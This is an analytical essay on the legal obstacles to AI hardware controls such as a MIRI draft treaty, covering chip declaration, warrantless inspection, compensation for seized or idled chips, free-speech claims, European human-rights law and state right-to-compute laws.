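Opponents also fear that a threshold aimed at a few companies will later be extended to everyone else. Barkley and Chinault make this argument in *right to compute explained*, written for the Abundance Institute, an American group that campaigns for lighter regulation of technology. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used computing thresholds that would have covered only the largest developers. Barkley and Chinault believe it would still have made lower thresholds easier to adopt, and they imagine officials telling a family that its home server needs special approval. Today's thresholds are unlikely to affect such a family, but it is reasonable to worry about lower ones. Executive Order 14110 started at about 101,000 H100s, while MIRI proposes 16 and accepts that the number may have to fall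 to eight.

A clause in the MIRI draft would make the proxy problem worse if a country copied it into its criminal code. Under the clause, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption prevents pointless arguments about motive between states, but it would probably be unconstitutional in an American criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a defendant's intent, so prosecutors would have to prove what each defendant was trying to do.

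### Declarations that amount to confessions

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the defendant had an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The registration duty at the time applied mainly to people who had obtained their weapons illegally, so anyone who registered was practically confessing. The Supreme Court held that a person who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination had a full defence to charges of failing to register a weapon or possessing an unregistered one.

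*Haynes* would not protect an ordinary owner who bought chips legally, because declaring them reveals no crime. It could protect an individual who bought smuggled chips, or one who had missed the deadline under a law that made undeclared possession a crime. Congress solved the same problem for firearms in 1968 by barring prosecutors from using registration details as evidence of offences committed before or at the time of registration. The Supreme Court upheld that solution in *United States v. Freed* (1971). A declaration law would need a similar clause, which would also reassure owners who had missed the deadline and wanted to come forward.

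Most owners of AI chips could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid declaring them, because they are companies. The US Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies do not have this privilege. Sole traders and private individuals do, but it only allows them to stay silent. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Court upheld a conviction for lying on a government form even though the defendant argued that the government had no right to ask the question. An individual who feared prosecution could therefore refuse to answer, but could still be convicted for declaring 16 chips instead of 24.

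### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and it applies to business premises as well as homes. There is an exception for closely regulated industries, which the Supreme Court applied in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
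- The regulations would not work without warrantless inspections.
- The statute limits when, where and how officials inspect, so that owners know what to expect.

Scher and colleagues point out that American inspectors already work permanently at some private sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Data centres do not have this long history of close regulation, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries.

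*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the ordinance down, five votes to four, because hoteliers had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they were punished. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. The Court declined to add hotels to that list, so data centres probably wouldn't qualify either.

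An authority could still make surprise inspections of data centres if it obtained warrants. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a judge can issue an administrative warrant without evidence against a business if the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan, which could include random selection. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the owner cannot clear the building before the visit. The US statute on chemical weapons has a similar procedure for international inspections, in which officials first ask the owner for consent and go to a judge if the owner refuses.

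Getting a warrant would take an authority some time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can exceed MIRI's threshold for requiring approval in about seven hours, so a court would need a judge on call. Small clusters in private homes would be harder to deal with, because constitutional protection is strongest there. To search somebody's garage for 17 chips, an authority would normally need specific evidence that they were there.

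### Moving, switching off and confiscating chips

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme to support raisin prices, which required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them. The Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects movable goods as well as land, and that the government would have had to pay for the raisins.

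A state that seized 24 declared H100s would owe their owner about $744,000 in compensation at the 2025 price. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take property for public purposes and pay the owners. The government would owe less under their draft, because relocated chips would stay in private ownership. Owners might still claim their moving costs, and a court would have to decide whether forced relocation counts as a taking.

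Under the draft, hardware must stay off if the Coalition Technical Body cannot verify that it is not doing prohibited work. It is harder to say whether this rule would entitle owners to compensation. They would keep their chips but could not use them, and AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. American courts usually judge such restrictions by a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A two-week shutdown would probably not require compensation, but the owner would have a much stronger claim after a three-year shutdown, which might destroy nearly all the chips' value.

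The US government paid no compensation when it ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, to destroy or surrender them in 2019. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court reasoned that federal law had already banned machine guns when the owners bought their bump stocks, so their rights had always been subject to that ban. A government could not easily use this argument against people who bought AI chips before any law restricted possessing them.

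Confiscation as a punishment follows separate rules. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash and failed to report it, as the law requires for sums above $10,000. He had obtained the money lawfully and was taking it abroad to repay a debt. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that confiscating all of it would be an excessive fine for a reporting offence. A university that knowingly failed to declare $744,000 worth of chips but used them only for lawful research could make a similar argument. Prosecutors would have a better case for confiscation if they could link the chips to a banned training run.

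### Code and computation as speech

Owners could also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software was protected speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which involved a program for copying protected DVDs, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed Congress to regulate what code does when a computer runs it.

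A rule about chips is less directly about speech than a rule about code, but a government can also restrict speech through the tools people need for it. Minnesota once placed a special tax on the paper and ink that publishers used, and exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large publishers had to pay. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few publishers. A developer could make the same complaint about a rule that applied only to chips used for language models.

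The threshold in MIRI's draft depends on speed and memory, not on a model's content, so courts would probably use the more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The government would need an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule could not restrict speech more than that aim required. A duty to file an inventory should pass. MIRI's restrictions on AI research would be much harder to defend, since they could stop people from publishing ideas based on their content. MIRI needs those restrictions to keep its hardware threshold at 16, so a court that struck them down would also weaken the hardware rule.

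### Crimes that come from a treaty

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far a treaty can extend federal criminal law. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly extended the statute to such a local crime. The other three thought the statute plainly covered what she did, but the Constitution gave Congress no power to punish it.

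*Bond* left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to carry out a treaty through laws that it might otherwise lack the power to pass. A law on AI chips would probably not need to rely on a treaty, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and nearly all AI chips cross state lines before anyone installs them. If Congress copied MIRI's joint-work test word for word, prosecutors could in theory charge volunteers whose home computers simulate proteins. A court would probably follow *Bond* and read the statute more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating the number of chips and the conduct it meant to punish.

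### European human-rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, and its court in Strasbourg usually asks whether a restriction is proportionate to its aim. With this more flexible test, it would probably reach results similar to those of American courts on most of these questions.

In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a businessman's trial unfair because prosecutors had used statements he was legally obliged to give to government inspectors. But in *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), it allowed Britain to punish car owners who refused to say who had been driving when a speed camera photographed their cars. The court reasoned that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain responsibilities, because cars can cause serious injury. A government could argue that people who own large clusters accept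 similar responsibilities, although the evidence that clusters are dangerous is much weaker.

Business premises have some protection too. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court found a violation after French investigators raided construction companies without a judge's authorisation. The court gives governments wide discretion over property. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), it rejected a complaint from a gun distributor after Britain banned most handguns. Britain had paid for the surrendered guns but not for the company's lost future business. A cloud provider that had to keep its chips switched off might therefore receive nothing for the customers it lost.

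The guarantee of free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights also covers equipment. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a company that wanted to receive foreign television with a satellite dish. A government would have to show that its chip rules were necessary in a democratic society, and a simple register would meet that standard more easily than a ban. In the European Union, Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits penalties that are disproportionate to the offence.

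A treaty on AI would not release European governments from these duties. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that a country remains responsible for human rights when it carries out obligations to an international organisation. The court is more lenient if the organisation protects rights to a comparable standard. An owner who could not challenge a decision of the Coalition Technical Body before an independent tribunal would have good grounds for a complaint.

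### Who would hold the power

The political objection to controlling AI hardware is that whoever controls it could abuse that power. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the best protection against the dangers of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports. If many people have powerful AI, no government or company can easily dominate the others.

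Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has an obvious interest in this argument. Wide access to a model also wouldn't give most people control over it, because they would run it on hardware that someone else could switch off. Meta and four other companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defenders could keep up if everyone had very capable AI. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to remain much cheaper to attack with than to defend against, so a single malicious user could do more damage than many responsible users could prevent.

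Conservative critics distrust the federal government more than AI companies. In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins agrees that advanced AI could threaten human freedom and security. He objects that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let one Cabinet-level agency decide which advanced models may exist. Officials could use that power to help politically connected companies or to promote an ideology, and a single mistake would affect the whole country. He prefers regulation by the states because it spreads power, though he admits companies could reasonably complain about 50 sets of rules.

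State regulation would work badly for hidden hardware because a truck can carry a cluster across a state line in an afternoon, and owners would move to the state with the weakest rules. Haskins's fear of political abuse is harder to answer. An agency that only keeps a register has little to trade for favours, but one that can refuse approval can ruin a company. The MIRI draft would create this power to refuse on an international scale. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would also have to give the Coalition Technical Body supervised access to all the code and training data. A French hospital that wanted to train a medium-sized model would depend on the goodwill of two foreign governments unless it received an exemption.

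A ban on large training runs could also protect the leading companies by letting them keep selling their existing models while barring newcomers from training better ones. But the ban would apply to the leaders' future models too, and newcomers could still compete on price and service because many capable older models are free to download.

MIRI concedes that governments could misuse its agreement by turning centralised hardware, monitored training and the tracking of researchers into tools of repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. If those people could control it, they might gain an irreversible economic and military advantage. Sanders also distrusts AI companies, and argues that it would be irresponsible to let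 them make their products more advanced when their own leaders admit they do not fully understand those products.

This reply is strong only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. If companies could build it within a decade, a chip register would be a small concentration of power that prevented a much larger one. Otherwise, the public would have given two governments extensive powers over computing and received little protection. The comparison also assumes that governments would use the extra time to create better institutions, but they might instead keep the new powers and do nothing about the problem.

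### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to give computing special legal protection. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first such law, treats the ownership and use of "computational resources" as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state constitution. If the government restricts private ownership or lawful use of these resources in a way that infringes those rights, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

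The definition of computational resources is very wide and includes hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks. A compelling interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

- requiring a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls
- acting against deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
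- dealing with nuisances that data centres cause, such as noise

These are only examples, so Montana could argue that preventing a catastrophe is another compelling interest. The preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing could endanger public health and safety. The law requires organisations that deploy AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* also lists a shutdown requirement and an annual risk review among the law's provisions, but the enacted text contains neither.

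The Act would do little to stop a national declaration law, because it restricts only the state and its local governments and explicitly does not affect federal law. Even a state register might survive a challenge under the Act, since filling in an inventory does not obviously restrict what an owner can do with a computer. A state rule that forced a laboratory to move its 24 H100s would be much more vulnerable. Montana's legislature could also repeal the Act or override it with a later law. The Act's protection for "lawful purposes" is somewhat circular, because the legislature decides what is lawful.

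The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators that favours free markets and limited government, promotes a model right-to-compute law for other states. The R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes it as essentially identical to Montana's. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) presents the model as part of ALEC's programme and recommends that legislators punish specific harmful conduct, use existing laws where possible, and avoid rules based on "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives". MIRI would answer that for extinction, unlike fraud, there can be no past cases to learn from.

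The idea has spread more slowly than its supporters hoped. The technology trade association NetChoice backed New Hampshire's bill, HB 1124. Its *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) describes the bill's test as strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts apply to legislation. The bill did not become law, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists its status as "interim study". New Hampshire's House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject, which would have been harder for later legislators to undo than a statute. In spring 2026, similar bills were pending in Ohio and South Carolina.

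### What each side might accept

Barkley and Chinault accept narrow rules for AI in critical infrastructure, including a requirement that people be able to override it, and would let the government restrict computing if it could prove it had a strong and specific reason. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse through shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. The table applies these positions to four common safeguards, and several entries are inferences from what each side has written.

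| Safeguard | Critics of hardware controls | Supporters of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| A sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it | Probably welcome, because the government would have to justify the law again | Unlikely for the halt itself, but possible for particular duties |
| Judicial warrants for inspections | Probably a minimum condition | Acceptable if judges act within hours and owners get no warning |
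| Research exemptions | Probably welcome, if broad and automatic | Acceptable for specific safe uses, with official approval |
| A higher threshold | Better than a low one, though Barkley and Chinault object to thresholds in principle | Unlikely, since MIRI may want to go down to eight |

Sunset clauses would be hardest to reconcile with MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until, for example, researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A fixed end date would also give developers a reason to stockpile chips and wait. But a halt with no end date could continue after the evidence stopped supporting it, particularly if both the United States and China had to agree to end it.

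A sunset clause would suit the duty to move chips better than the duty to declare them. Scher and colleagues want small clusters moved to central facilities mainly because today's chips lack secure ways to report their own use. They estimate that researchers would need two to five years to develop good ones, and they hope that engineers could then adapt existing chips within another one or two years. Legislators could let the duty to move expire after seven years and keep the duty to declare. If the technology was late, anyone who wanted to extend the duty to move would have to explain the delay in public.

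The MIRI draft already allows research exemptions. The Coalition Technical Body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considered safe, even for some training runs above the 10^24 FLOP limit. The United States or China could veto any exception. A university would get more certainty from a rule that let it keep up to, say, 64 H100s on its own premises if it declared them and accepted a power meter. But at 40% utilisation those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months, so inspectors would still have to visit.

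Raising the threshold to 1,000 H100-equivalents would remove many of the legal difficulties. Nearly every owner required to declare would be a company or a large institution with lawyers, and few inspections would involve a private home. But anyone could then keep 999 H100s without declaring them, and in about a month those chips could complete a training run that MIRI wants to ban.
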